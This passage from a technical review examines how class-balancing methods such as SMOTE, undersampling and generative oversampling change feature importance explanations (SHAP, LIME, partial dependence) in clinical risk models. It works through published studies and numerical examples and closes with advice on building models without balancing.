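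Liu, Ning and colleagues nevertheless recommend a balanced background in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*. They studied intensive care patients, 8.8% of whom died, and argue that a background of mostly survivors sets the baseline too low and so probably exaggerates the SHAP values of patients who died. But SHAP values are by definition measured from the baseline, and a high-risk patient is far from the average patient. A better reason for their proposal is that backgrounds are often small. A random sample of 100 patients would contain only about nine who died, so the average could depend heavily on who those nine were. A larger sample in natural proportions would also solve that problem.

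A modeller can end up with a balanced background without choosing one. If they supply no background data, the SHAP package's tree explainer uses the model's stored counts of how many training patients went down each branch. If the training data were balanced, this background is too, even when all the patients in the plot are real.

Balancing can also change the correlations between features. For example, if two features are unrelated within each outcome group but both average 0.8 standard deviations higher in patients with the event, their correlation is under 0.01 at a 1% event fraction and about 0.14 after balancing, because half the records now tend to have higher values on both. This affects conditional SHAP, which estimates missing features from the known ones instead of drawing them independently, because each feature now provides more information about the other.

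Researchers can avoid these effects by using the same background for models trained with and without balancing. Stańdo, Cavus and Biecek (2023) did this in *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems* by calculating every explanation on test data they had set aside before balancing.

### Artificial patients and units of measurement

Random resampling leaves the coefficients of a well-specified logistic regression unchanged apart from sampling noise, but SMOTE can alter them because its synthetic patients have up to a third less variance than real ones. This loss of variance can be larger for one feature than for another, which can change their order of importance.

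Linear discriminant analysis, an older relative of logistic regression, makes this easy to calculate. It assumes that both outcome groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. For uncorrelated features and groups of equal size, each coefficient is

coefficient = difference between the group averages / average variance within the groups

Suppose systolic blood pressure and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, predict an outcome equally well. Measured in standard deviations, each averages 0.8 higher in patients with the event than in patients without it, and has a variance of 1 in both groups. Both coefficients are then 0.80.

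If a modeller runs SMOTE on the raw values, blood pressure almost completely determines which patients count as neighbours, because its standard deviation is 20 mmHg and that of creatinine is 0.3 mg/dL. Neighbours have nearly identical blood pressures, so interpolating between them preserves almost all of the variance in blood pressure. Their creatinine values differ almost as much as those of two random patients, so interpolation shrinks the variance of creatinine towards two-thirds of its original value.

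| Feature | Variance, patients without the event | Variance, patients with the event after SMOTE | Average variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Creatinine | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Creatinine now looks 20% more important, so an explanation on the log-odds scale will rank it first, even though blood pressure is an equally good predictor. This ranking depends on the units of measurement. If the hospital had recorded blood pressure in kilopascals and creatinine in micromoles per litre, the standard deviations would have been about 2.7 and 27. Creatinine would then have determined the neighbours, and blood pressure would have ranked first.

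Standardising the features before running SMOTE restores the tie in this example. With many features, a smaller imbalance between features probably remains, because neighbours tend to be alike on features that rise and fall together, and those features keep more of their variance than a feature unrelated to the rest. Blagus and Lusa found that SMOTE did not benefit discriminant analysis even with few features, so this example is not a reason to combine SMOTE with discriminant analysis.

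The fractional diabetes values that plain SMOTE creates can distort importance more severely if a flexible model learns to treat them as a sign of the event. When the background is the balanced training data, many reference records contain these fractions. Real patients can then get a negative SHAP value for diabetes whether or not they have it, and diabetes can rank high for a reason unrelated to the disease.

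### A different fitted model

Even with the same scale and background, two models can rank features differently because they learned from different records. In the running example, undersampling leaves 200 of the 10,000 patients. Suppose two uncorrelated features have true coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4 per standard deviation. By the rule for weak predictors, a logistic regression ranks the weaker feature higher about 24% of the time when trained on all the patients and about 31% of the time after undersampling.

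If the correlation between the features is 0.8, as it might be for systolic and diastolic blood pressure, the figures are 38% and 41%. Correlated features carry much of the same information, so it is hard to tell from the data how to divide the credit between them. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 100 events and would exist without balancing. When a ranking changes after undersampling, the original ranking may also have been unreliable.

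Balancing can also change a tree because class proportions affect how it chooses splits. A common rule is to choose the split that most reduces impurity, the chance that two patients drawn at random from the same group have different outcomes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will have another event. Of the 500 patients who have had a previous heart attack, 30 will have another event, as will 80 of the 4,000 patients over 65. Splitting on previous heart attack reduces impurity more in these data, but splitting on age reduces it more if the patients who will have another event are copied until the two classes are equal in size.

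| Possible first split | Impurity removed, original data | Impurity removed, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Previous heart attack | 1.3% | 11% |
| Age over 65 | 0.7% | 17% |

The tree splits on previous heart attack in the original data and on age in the balanced data. Class weights would have the same effect, so the change does not come from random sampling. Elkan's argument that class proportions matter little to the classifications of standard trees can still hold, because a deeper tree will probably use the other feature at its next split. The predictions may then be similar even though the explanation gives the features different importance.

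Stańdo and colleagues simulated data with three unrelated features whose true effects they knew, and measured how much balancing changed the shape of each feature's partial dependence curve. Undersampling changed the curves least for logistic regression and most for XGBoost, as one would expect if trees are more sensitive to which records remain. The oversampling methods changed them more for logistic regression than for random forests, probably in part because of the scale effect. The measure ignores a uniform vertical shift, but adding a constant to the log-odds also changes the steepness of a probability curve.

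A change in the ranking does not show that either model is worse. Fisher and colleagues point out that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features, which is called the Rashomon effect. They propose reporting a feature's lowest and highest permutation importance among all models of a given type whose error is close to that of a reference model. If the range for creatinine runs from 1.0 to 1.6, some good models do not use creatinine at all, and its rank in any one model means little.

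### What an explanation can be wrong about

An explanation can correctly describe a distorted model. In the SMOTE example, a SHAP plot that ranks creatinine above blood pressure is accurate because the fitted model does give creatinine more weight. The error comes from the training data, so a better explanation method would not remove it.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, showed the same kind of error without balancing. They simulated a risk that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model, which could not fit the curve, began to give weight to irrelevant features. A faithful explanation of that model would list those features as important.

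An explanation can also describe its model inaccurately. The simple model that LIME fits may approximate the original model poorly, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well their predictions match. Partial dependence can mislead when features are correlated, because it averages predictions for combinations that hardly occur, such as a systolic pressure of 100 with a diastolic pressure of 110. Accumulated local effects, which Stańdo and colleagues also used, avoids most of this problem by adding up small changes in the prediction among patients whose values are close to the one in question. These errors can occur with or without balancing, and switching methods or checking the fit can reduce them.

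Some explanations disagree because they define importance differently. Suppose a model uses systolic pressure and ignores diastolic pressure. The standard version of SHAP gives diastolic pressure a value of zero. The conditional version gives it some credit, because knowing a patient's diastolic pressure helps to predict the systolic one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the relationships in the data. If the model was trained on balanced data, a user who wants to understand those relationships must also choose between the hospital's data and the balanced copy.

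Explanations don't identify the causes of disease, whether or not the data are balanced. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that a causal reading needs assumptions that researchers rarely state. If doctors prescribe a drug mainly to people with heart disease, a model may list the drug among the strongest predictors of a heart attack even though it prevents some heart attacks. Balancing the data could change the drug's rank, but a doctor couldn't use either rank to predict what would happen if a patient stopped taking it.

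## How much did explanations change when researchers tested this?

Most studies that compared explanations before and after balancing found a change, but its reported size varies widely. Liu found a correlation of 0.96 between SHAP rankings with and without SMOTE, while Rai and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the top features kept their position. These figures are closer than they look because the two studies measured agreement differently. The studies also differed in how rare the outcome was and how many real cases each model learned from.

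### One pair of rankings, four scores

Suppose a model ranks ten features, and after balancing, the first and second swap places, as do the third and fourth, and so on. The studies in this section use four scores that would rate this change very differently.

| Measure | How it works | Score in this example | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank agreement | Features in the same position in both lists, divided by all features in either list | 0% | Rai and colleagues |
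| Jaccard similarity | Features in both lists, divided by all features in either list | 100% | Rai and colleagues |
| Kendall's τ | Share of feature pairs in the same order, minus the share in opposite order | 0.78 | Tyrovolas and colleagues |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between the two sets of positions | 0.94 | Liu |

No feature moved by more than one place, and a doctor would learn much the same from either list. Exact rank agreement is the strictest measure. If one new feature enters at the top of a list of ten and pushes the others down a place, no rank matches, although nine of the ten features remain. Kendall's τ is the easiest to interpret, because the share of feature pairs that changed order is (1 − τ)/2, or 11% in the first example.

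### Changes in the shape of curves

Stańdo and colleagues tested whether balancing changes the relationship a model learns between each feature and the outcome. They used 21 public datasets with 1.5 to 130 majority records per minority record. Few are medical, though one is the mammography data that Chawla and colleagues used to test SMOTE. They balanced each dataset with random undersampling, random oversampling, SMOTE, Borderline-SMOTE, SMOTE-Tomek and Near Miss, which keeps the majority records closest to the minority class. They fitted logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and drew partial dependence curves for every feature before and after balancing.

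To compare two curves, the researchers subtract one from the other at many points and take the standard deviation of the differences. The result is 0 if the curves are identical or differ by a constant amount. It is about 0.58 if one rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 while the other falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.

All six balancing methods substantially changed the curves of logistic regression. Near Miss changed the curves most overall. XGBoost's curves changed least after random oversampling, a combination Stańdo and colleagues call safe.

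The changes in logistic regression probably come from the probability scale, because a shifted intercept makes the curves steeper even when the coefficients stay the same. The median dataset in the study had about nine majority records for each minority record. Balancing at that ratio would turn a curve that rises from 5% to 30% into one that rises from 32% to 79%, a change of about 0.07 on the study's measure. The chart of changes on the 21 datasets only goes up to 0.07, so a shifted intercept could account for most of the change in logistic regression.

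The same shift affects the researchers' advice on choosing a balancing method. They plot each method's gain in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) against the change in the curves, and recommend methods with a large gain and a small change. The shift changes the curves and also raises balanced accuracy at the 50% threshold, so a logistic regression that has learned nothing new would appear on the plot to perform better and behave differently.

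Stańdo and colleagues also found that permutation importance differed significantly between the original and balanced models in 40% to 53% of tests for five of the balancing methods, and in 51% to 79% for Near Miss. They did not measure how often two models fitted to different samples of the original data would differ, so some of these differences may come from refitting the model rather than from balancing. The most stable combinations of model and balancing method also differed between the two measures.

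### Lung cancer in general practice records

Rai and colleagues ran a much larger test on real patients, using British general practice records of 8,412 people with lung cancer and 1,390,070 without it. They trained XGBoost, a random forest and a neural network to predict the disease from 27 features, including age, smoking, chronic lung disease and recent symptoms.

The researchers trained reference models on equal numbers of people with and without lung cancer, obtained by undersampling. They trained other models on data in which 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% or the natural 0.6% of people had the disease. For 100 test patients, they compared the ten features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest in each of these models with the top ten from the same method in the balanced reference model.

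Agreement fell as cases became rarer. At the natural proportion, exact rank agreement was below 10% for every model with both explanation methods. It was below 5% for SHAP when the researchers analysed people with and without lung cancer separately. Two random rankings of 27 features would score about 2%, so the models' rankings had little in common by this measure. The overlap between the top-ten lists was also lowest at the natural proportion. Rai and colleagues describe it as "relatively high" only at the 40% proportion.

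All these differences were statistically significant, but that means little. The tests compared agreement with the balanced model against that model's perfect agreement with itself, so they show only that agreement was less than perfect. A second balanced model trained on a different sample would probably also differ significantly.

A more serious problem with the design is that every training set had 13,460 people, so lowering the proportion of cases also lowered their number. The balanced set had 6,730 people with lung cancer and the natural-proportion set had 82, or about three per feature. A model trained on so few cases would produce an unreliable ranking whatever the class proportions were.

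The table uses the rule for weak predictors to estimate how much this matters. It compares the expected standard errors with those of the balanced model, and gives the chance that a logistic regression would rank two uncorrelated features in the wrong order if their true coefficients were 0.5 and 0.4 per standard deviation.

| Training data | People with lung cancer | People without | Standard error, relative to balanced | Chance of wrong order |
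|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced reference | 6,730 | 6,730 | 1.0 | below 0.01% |
| 10% with lung cancer | 1,346 | 12,114 | 1.7 | 0.7% |
| Natural proportion, as tested | 82 | 13,378 | 6.4 | 26% |
| All the training records (not tested) | 6,730 | 1,112,055 | 0.7 | below 0.01% |

The last row describes the model a hospital would build if it chose not to balance its data. It has the natural proportion of cases and should be more precise than the balanced reference because no patients are discarded. Rai and colleagues did not train this model, so their study cannot separate the effect of class proportions from the effect of having few cases.

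The models' performance also suggests a shortage of cases. The AUROC of XGBoost and the neural network fell as cases became rarer. Changing the class proportions alone usually has little effect on AUROC, but losing 99% of the cases would reduce it. The random forest's AUROC stayed fairly steady at every proportion, yet its rank agreement also dropped below 10%, apparently because it used different features that ranked patients about equally well.

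Rai and colleagues give the SHAP values from both XGBoost models for one lung cancer patient. Smoking had a value of 0.16 in the balanced model, where it was the second most important feature, and 0.05 in the natural-proportion model, where it was third. They present this as a weakening of the explanation. But five percentage points is a very large increase if the natural-proportion model's average prediction is below 1%, while sixteen points is a moderate one if the balanced model's average is near 50%.

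### Artificial patients and feature rankings

Rai and colleagues balanced by undersampling only. Other studies have examined SMOTE and the generators that learn a distribution.

Tyrovolas and colleagues tried to stop artificial patients from changing the ranking of features. Their method, K-IPO, works with any generator:

1. Rank the features in the original training data by importance.
2. Generate a block of artificial minority records.
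3. Add the block provisionally and rank the features again.
4. Keep the block if Kendall's τ between the new and the original ranking is above a chosen minimum, such as 0.7.
5. Otherwise, divide the block into smaller pieces and test each one, and generate a new block if too few pieces pass.

The researchers compared it with five generators on 20 datasets, most of which had at least about ten majority records for every minority record. Ten of the datasets include categorical variables. These are the τ values for those ten after each method balanced the data.

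| Method | Median τ | Range | Feature pairs that changed order, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-IPO | 0.93 | 0.84 to 1.00 | 4% |
| SMOTE-NC or SMOTE-N | 0.72 | 0.33 to 0.86 | 14% |
| Gaussian copula | 0.72 | 0.47 to 1.00 | 14% |
| TVAE | 0.44 | −0.07 to 0.88 | 28% |
| CTGAN | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.96 | 33% |
| TabDDPM | 0.17 | −0.29 to 0.47 | 41% |

At 50%, the new order would be unrelated to the old one, so the diffusion model TabDDPM often came close to randomizing the ranking. CTGAN was not much better. SMOTE did better on data with only numerical features, where a variant of it scored 0.9 or more on at least five of the ten datasets. SMOTE's difficulty with categorical features is expected, because SMOTE-NC makes rare categories even rarer.

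The generators also differed in how often they could satisfy K-IPO with a minimum τ of 0.7. SMOTE produced enough acceptable records on all 20 datasets. CTGAN failed on 3, the Gaussian copula on 6, TVAE on 9 and TabDDPM on 11.

A method could predict well without preserving the ranking. On a dataset from collaborative robots, Tyrovolas and colleagues found that CTGAN gave the best predictions of any method but had a τ of 0.02.

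These figures describe feature rankings computed from the data, not from a fitted model. Tyrovolas and colleagues rank features by the ANOVA F-score, which compares the difference between the two groups' averages with the variation within the groups. K-IPO had or tied for the best τ on all 20 datasets. This is expected, because it rejects any block with a low τ.

The F-score's ranking of features can also change when the artificial records are perfect. Suppose feature A has a gap of 1 between the classes and a variance of 1 in both. Feature B has a gap of 1.1, with a variance of 1 in the majority class and 2 in the minority class. With ten majority records per minority record, the average variance of B is about 1.09, and B ranks first. After balancing, its average variance is 1.5, and A ranks first. Random oversampling, which only duplicates records, would reverse the order in the same way.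 Tyrovolas and colleagues did not include it in their comparisons, so some of the changes they attribute to the generators may come from the new class proportions.

They also measured how far the top features of three fitted models (a random forest, a neural network and a model that is interpretable by design) overlapped with the features chosen by seven statistical criteria. K-IPO had the highest overlap on 15 of the 20 datasets. But on the ten datasets in the table, its overlap was typically only about 0.03 higher than SMOTE's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the ranking in the data almost intact therefore did little to improve the models' explanations.

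Even that small gain is uncertain, because the test data seem to have been balanced too. Tyrovolas and colleagues say they left the test set untouched, in its original proportions. But on the airline data, their K-IPO models had a balanced accuracy of 0.811 and an F1 score of 0.788. With ten majority records per minority record, a model with that balanced accuracy cannot have an F1 score above 0.77. If the test data included artificial records, the explanations partly describe how the models handle them.

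For a master's thesis at Lund University, *Hyperparameter Sensitivity of SMOTE and its Effects on Model Explainability*, Holmin (2026) trained XGBoost on 11 medical datasets with different SMOTE settings and measured the percentage change in the average size of SHAP and LIME values compared with no oversampling. Creating more artificial patients produced larger changes in SHAP values, and both SHAP and LIME values changed more in more imbalanced datasets. Changing the number of neighbours, altering how SMOTE picks a point on the line between two patients, or adding random noise made no systematic difference.

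This pattern is more consistent with a shift in the predicted odds than with distortion from interpolation. The odds shift grows with the number of artificial patients and with the original imbalance, but it doesn't depend on the position of each artificial patient. Holmin's measure is based on the size of the SHAP values, so if balancing doubled every value, that would count as a 100% change in the thesis even though the ranking stayed the same.

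The study that found little change, by Liu, used data for which theory predicts little change. Liu compared SHAP rankings from gradient boosting with and without SMOTE on credit data with 48 features. The minority class made up 300 of the 1,000 records, so balancing multiplies the minority-class odds by only 2.3. The top features kept the same order and roughly the same importance. Liu concludes that, for this dataset, SMOTE damages the probability scale but leaves what the model has learned largely intact.

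The correlation of 0.96 covers all 48 features, so it could be high even if the two models disagreed about the top few, as long as they agreed on which dozens of features are nearly useless. That does not seem to have happened here. Of the five datasets in the calibration study, the yeast data would have been a much stricter test because it has 70 majority records for each minority record. Liu describes the SHAP comparison as an initial check and leaves the other datasets for future work.

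### Implausible features in the stroke data

After applying SMOTE to the stroke data, Gholampour used SHAP and tree-based importance to explain the two best models, XGBoost and CatBoost, and compared the results with medical knowledge. Place of residence and type of work ranked highest. Hypertension and heart disease, two of the best-established causes of stroke, ranked lower, and glucose did not stand out. Gholampour takes these contradictions as a reason to doubt the clinical validity of SMOTE.

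The suspicion is reasonable, but the article gives no feature ranking from before SMOTE, so readers can't tell what SMOTE changed. The models barely predicted the outcome on the original data (AUROC below 0.57), so a ranking from them would not mean much either. Everyone in the dataset was also over 78, and risk factors that matter in the general population may predict the outcome less well at that age.

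Fractional category codes could explain why these features ranked highest, if the software averaged the codes and the models learned to treat fractions as a sign of stroke. If half of the stroke patients lived in a town and the software paired them at random, half of the artificial patients would have a fractional residence code. For a condition that 10% of the stroke patients had, 18% of the artificial patients would have a fractional code. The features that divide patients most evenly would therefore gain the most importance, whether or not they affect strokes.

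Pairing would have been close to random unless Gholampour rescaled the features first, because the variance of glucose in these data (3,322) is far larger than that of body mass index (29) or age (0.7).

### Balanced reference patients for SHAP

Researchers can also balance the data they use to explain a model. Liu and colleagues, who did not write the calibration study, kept one model fixed and changed only the patients they gave to SHAP. The model was a neural network that predicted death from 21 measurements, using data from 44,918 people in intensive care. They had trained it with class weights that made a death count about 11.5 times as much as a survival, and its AUROC was 0.827.

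Researchers first balanced the background data, then also balanced the group of patients whose predictions they explained. The most and least important features stayed roughly the same. Blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function), age and oxygen saturation were among the features whose ranking hardly changed.

The researchers then inspected a plot of every patient's SHAP values for "abnormal" points, where a patient's value went against the general trend for a feature. For example, one SHAP value for age did not fit the pattern of older patients having a higher risk. Of 14 such points, 11 disappeared when the researchers balanced the background data, and two more disappeared when they balanced the patients being explained. The last belonged to a patient with an unusually high chloride level, whom they regard as a genuine outlier.

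Fewer odd points may not mean better explanations. A patient's point can depart from the trend because the neural network treats age differently when, say, blood pressure is very low, and a doctor might want to know that. The second step also cut the number of patients in the plot from 8,982 to 1,579, so the two points may have disappeared because those patients were removed.

The first step is more interesting because the same patients and model produced different SHAP values. In a model that only adds up the effects of its features, changing the background sample shifts every patient's value for a given feature by the same amount, so an outlier remains one. The outliers could have disappeared only because of interactions between features in the network or errors in estimating the SHAP values from a limited background sample.

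Liu and colleagues also used a more objective test. They trained a new network on the top 3 features from each ranking, then the top 4, and so on up to 20. Features from the balanced rankings generally gave a higher AUROC than features from the original one. This is useful evidence for anyone who uses SHAP to select features for a shorter model, but it comes from one dataset and one explained model. The test measures which features predict well together, so a ranking could do worse on it and still describe the original network more accurately.

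### Which ranking is right?

These two studies used opposite standards for comparison. Rai and colleagues used the balanced model because most earlier studies balance their data, while Tyrovolas and colleagues used the original data because they aimed to preserve it. The same disagreement between two rankings would therefore count against imbalanced data in the first study and against oversampling in the second. Common practice does not make the balanced model accurate, and a ranking from original data with very few cases may not be worth preserving.

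The best evidence for the balanced model is that its curves look medically sensible. In Rai and colleagues' balanced XGBoost model, the predicted risk of lung cancer rose steadily with age and was highest for heavy current smokers. The XGBoost model trained on natural proportions had an erratic age curve and a less orderly smoking curve. The neural network's age curve was roughly straight in both versions, but the version trained on natural proportions predicted a higher risk for former heavy smokers than for current heavy smokers.

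A doctor would be right to distrust the natural-proportion models because of these faults. The faults probably come from having only 82 cases, since smoking alone had nine categories, with about nine cases each on average. The random forest, which handles noisy data better because it averages many trees, produced plausible curves for both features from both training sets.

A plausible shape also does not show that a curve's height is right. The balanced XGBoost curve for age peaked near 60%, in a population where 0.6% of people had lung cancer. Correcting for the undersampling would lower that peak to roughly 0.9%. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that undersampling inflates the predicted probabilities and that the balanced reference may introduce biases of its own.

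In a 2024 study of credit scoring by Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan, explanations varied less between training runs when the data were more balanced. Stable explanations are not necessarily accurate, though, because a model distorted by SMOTE could give the same wrong ranking of features every time.

The original data are a better standard when there are plenty of cases, because they describe the patients the doctor will see and a model trained without balancing can use every record. With few cases, neither ranking is reliable.

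Simulations could show whether balancing makes explanations more or less accurate, because the researcher knows the true importance of each feature. Stańdo and colleagues simulated three features with true coefficients of 2.9, −3.7 and 1.2, but they compared the balanced models with the unbalanced ones and did not compare either with the true values. At their most extreme imbalance, the minority class made up about 20% of the records, and the shifted intercept alone would have changed the strongest feature's curve by about 0.06. The coefficients are also so far apart that almost any reasonable model would rank the features correctly.

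*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) simulated a harder case, with two groups of five features and a correlation of 0.8 within each group. At each level of imbalance, the researchers trained 30 models and counted how often two models disagreed about which of two features in the same group mattered more. With equal classes, 7 of the 20 same-group pairs were unstable. With three majority records per minority record, 19 were unstable, and with five or more, all 20 were.

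The worst feature pair was nearly as unstable in the balanced data as in the imbalanced data. Its disagreement rate was 0.48 with equal classes and 0.517 at every level of imbalance. With 30 models, a rate of 0.48 means that 19 models put the two features in one order and 11 put them in the other, and a rate of 0.517 means an even split.

This result sometimes supports having balanced data, but not using resampling to balance it. *The Attribution Impossibility* attributes the instability to the weak signal from a small minority class. Its balanced datasets seem to have contained additional genuine minority records, which no resampling method can supply. The simulation measures whether models agree with one another, so it cannot show whether training on resampled data brings a ranking closer to the true one.

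## When is balancing justified, and what can be done instead?

Balancing does the least harm when nobody will read the predicted risks. Suppose a clinic has 50 screening places a week and offers them to the 50 patients a model ranks highest. The clinic needs only the ranking, so inflated risks alone don't change who is offered a place, and balancing is worthwhile if it improves the top of the ranking. A higher AUROC does not guarantee this improvement. Undersampling raised the AUROC of the low blood glucose forest but lowered its average precision, and precision would probably matter more to a clinic with few places.

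Some models output only a label, such as "refer" or "do not refer", without a score, so doctors can't adjust the decision threshold. Elkan showed that changing the class proportions in the training data can make such a model account for how serious each kind of mistake is. The proportions this requires will rarely be equal.

A very large dataset is a practical reason to undersample. Andersen and colleagues used 3.66 million blood glucose measurements, of which 1.85% were low. Keeping every low measurement and five others for each would leave about 406,000 records, or 11% of the total. Keeping five event-free records per event loses little precision, as in the running example. A modeller can also try out settings on the small sample and fit the final model to all the records. If the final model is fitted to the reduced data, the odds formula adjusts its predictions back to the original event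 fraction.

Balancing may still help an algorithm that learns badly from rare events. Support vector machines often ranked patients better after undersampling, and random forests sometimes did. Neural networks may benefit because they learn from small batches of records. At a 1% event fraction, 72% of random batches of 32 patients contain nobody with the event. Before balancing for any of these algorithms, a modeller should check whether a logistic regression fitted to the original data does just as well, since it often has.

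### What the theory assumes

*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) shows why balancing is appealing. Suppose a blood marker is normally distributed and averages two standard deviations higher in patients with a disease than in everyone else. By the paper's formula, a classifier that knew both distributions exactly and flagged everyone whose risk exceeded 50% would miss 16% of cases if half the population had the disease, but 90% if 1% had it. A better model could not help, because this classifier is already the best possible one at that threshold. Among 10,000 people with 100 cases, it would find about 10 cases and raise about 5 false alarms. The rule for the balanced population would find about 84 cases and raise about 1,570 false alarms.

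They argue that modellers who balance are trying to do well in a hypothetical population with equal groups. They divide a model's excess error in that population into a part from the limited sample and a part from any mismatch between the added records and real patients with the event. For random oversampling, the total is no worse, up to logarithmic factors, than if the modeller had trained on 2n real people from the balanced population, where n is the number of real patients with the event. In the running example, 2n is 200, the same number of people that undersampling would leave, and their guarantee for undersampling is about the same. They prefer undersampling when computing power is limited and random oversampling when data are scarce.

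SMOTE has the same guarantee plus the slow term that Ahmad and colleagues also found, (k/n)^(1/d), where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, Xia and Klusowski expect SMOTE's excess error, relative to that of random oversampling, to grow like

n^(1/2 − 1/d)

This ratio is 1 for two features and about 5 for seven features and 100 events. It compares two upper limits, so it is only a rough guide, but their simulations agreed with it. In logistic regressions fitted to data with 10% events, SMOTE had the larger excess error in nearly every run, and its disadvantage grew with the number of features. They recommend random oversampling over SMOTE unless there are few features.

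Lyu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the distortion from SMOTE. If there are more than two features and interpolation changes the model's error in a consistent direction, the distortion shrinks no faster than that same slow term, so the term is not just an artefact of loose mathematics. They tested their correction on heart ultrasound images from 9,012 videos, 14% of which showed severely weakened pumping. With ordinary SMOTE, the correction made no clear difference and did better in only 7 of 20 random splits of the data. When the researchers deliberately pulled the artificial records towards the average of their group, the correction did better in all 20.

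Ahmad and colleagues also ran simulations, with 1,000 training records and usually 10% events. SMOTE's settings hardly affected logistic regression, but they did affect a nearest-neighbour classifier, which in one experiment did best when SMOTE used 45 to 60 neighbours instead of the usual 5. With about 100 events, SMOTE would then pair each patient who had an event with one from roughly the closest half of that group.

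They also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier on the original data, with its threshold lowered to the event fraction. Its average error across the two outcome groups was clearly lower than with ordinary SMOTE. In the simulations, a method that adds random noise to copies of real patients did even better, which is some of the better evidence for oversampling. On five real datasets, none of them medical, that method mostly performed about as well as SMOTE.

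*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) gives the best theoretical argument for deleting records. It shows that if the modeller assumes very little about how the features relate to the outcome, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than undersampling. Logistic regression assumes much more, and if its assumptions are right, keeping the event-free patients that undersampling would delete makes its coefficients more precise.

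The guarantees depend on conditions that a modeller can partly check:

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Xia and Klusowski, random oversampling | Each outcome group looks the same in the data and in the target population. The algorithm can represent the true risks. The error on any one patient has an upper limit. |
| Xia and Klusowski, SMOTE | The same, plus features with a limited range and predictions that change smoothly with the features. |
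| Ahmad and colleagues, SMOTE | Features with a limited range and no thinly populated regions among patients with the event. Smooth predictions. The model sees only artificial patients with the event, not the real ones. |
| Lyu and colleagues, corrected SMOTE | The generator distorts the model's error about equally in both outcome groups. Events make up at least a fixed share of the data. |

Decision trees and random forests do not meet the smoothness condition because their predictions jump at every split, so Xia and Klusowski advise against combining them with SMOTE.

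More basically, all these results measure success in a population with equal groups. A model can do very well there and still give every patient in the clinic the wrong risk. Xia and Klusowski extend their results to other target proportions, so a modeller could choose ones that reflect the clinical harm of each kind of error. They also analyse training on the original data and then multiplying the predicted odds by (1 − π)/π, where π is the event fraction. This needs no artificial patients. Their error limit for this method is roughly ten times as large at a 1% event fraction, but the limit has to hold for every algorithm. In large samples, a correctly specified logistic regression fitted to the original data is as precise as any standard method can be.

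### Building a model without balancing

1. Check that there are enough events for the number of predictors.
2. Train on all the original records. Tune the settings with a measure that uses the predicted risks, such as the Brier score, and not with accuracy.
3. Ask clinicians how many unnecessary treatments they would accept for each necessary one. If the answer is m, the threshold is 1/(m + 1). If they disagree, use a range of thresholds.
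4. Report a calibration plot, the calibration intercept and slope, and the net benefit over that range, compared with treating everyone and treating no one.
5. Validate the model on patients it has not seen, at their original event fraction, and repeat every modelling step inside any cross-validation.

For the first step, the statistician Richard Riley and colleagues published a formula in 2019 that replaces the old rule of ten events per predictor:

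minimum number of patients = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

P is the number of predictor terms, and a category with four levels uses three of them. S is the target calibration slope in new patients, usually 0.9. R² measures how much of the variation in the outcome the model is likely to explain. Its maximum is low for rare outcomes, about 0.106 when 1% of patients have the event. If the model reaches 15% of that maximum, each term needs 561 patients, or between five and six events. The running example, with 10,000 patients and 100 events, could then support about 17 terms.

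In a 2014 simulation study, *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg and colleagues concluded that flexible algorithms (random forests, support vector machines and neural networks) may need over ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression. Few medical datasets with rare outcomes have that many events.

The cardiac surgery study by Miguel-Medina and colleagues illustrates the problem, with 325 patients, about 26 deaths and 45 columns of predictors. If the predictors reach 15% of the maximum possible Cox-Snell R², as assumed above, Riley's formula requires about 6,100 patients. Even if they reached half the maximum, it would require about 1,700. The model's AUROC of 0.968 therefore needs another explanation. One may be that the predictors include postoperative complications and major adverse cardiac events, neither of which is known before surgery. The latter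 category often includes death.

The study also shows why the threshold should be based on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms. The researchers chose the threshold that maximised 0.6 × sensitivity + 0.4 × the area under the precision-recall curve. That area does not depend on the threshold, so the threshold affects the score only through sensitivity, which is highest when the model flags everyone. The rule therefore gives no weight to false alarms, although the researchers meant it to.

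The test data also need enough events to check calibration. With 20 events, the 95% margin of error for the calibration intercept is about ±0.44, so a model whose predicted odds were 50% too high could appear well calibrated. With 100 events, the margin is about ±0.2.

### When there are too few events

A team with 30 events can build a model with a few predictors, chosen from earlier research and not by testing dozens of candidates on the same 30 patients. Penalised regression helps to limit overfitting. Ridge regression, for example, minimises

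error summed over all patients + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, so the predictions become less extreme. Modellers usually choose the strength of the penalty, λ, by cross-validation, which is unreliable with few events, so a penalty cannot make up for having far too many predictors.

If a published score exists, it may be better for a hospital to re-estimate only its intercept, or its intercept and slope, than to build a new model. In the Vietnamese heart failure study, an existing bedside score gave more accurate risks than six new models trained with SMOTE and class weights. Another option, which Xia and Klusowski mention from the literature, is to use an intermediate outcome that is less rare than the one of interest.

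Pooling data is the only one of these options that adds real events. Pooling data from five hospitals with 100 events each would cut the coefficients' standard errors by more than half, compared with one hospital alone. If privacy rules prevent the hospitals from sharing records, they can use federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own patients and shares only model updates. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, cites an example in which 20 institutions predicted COVID-19 outcomes, but notes that differences between hospitals remain an unsolved problem.

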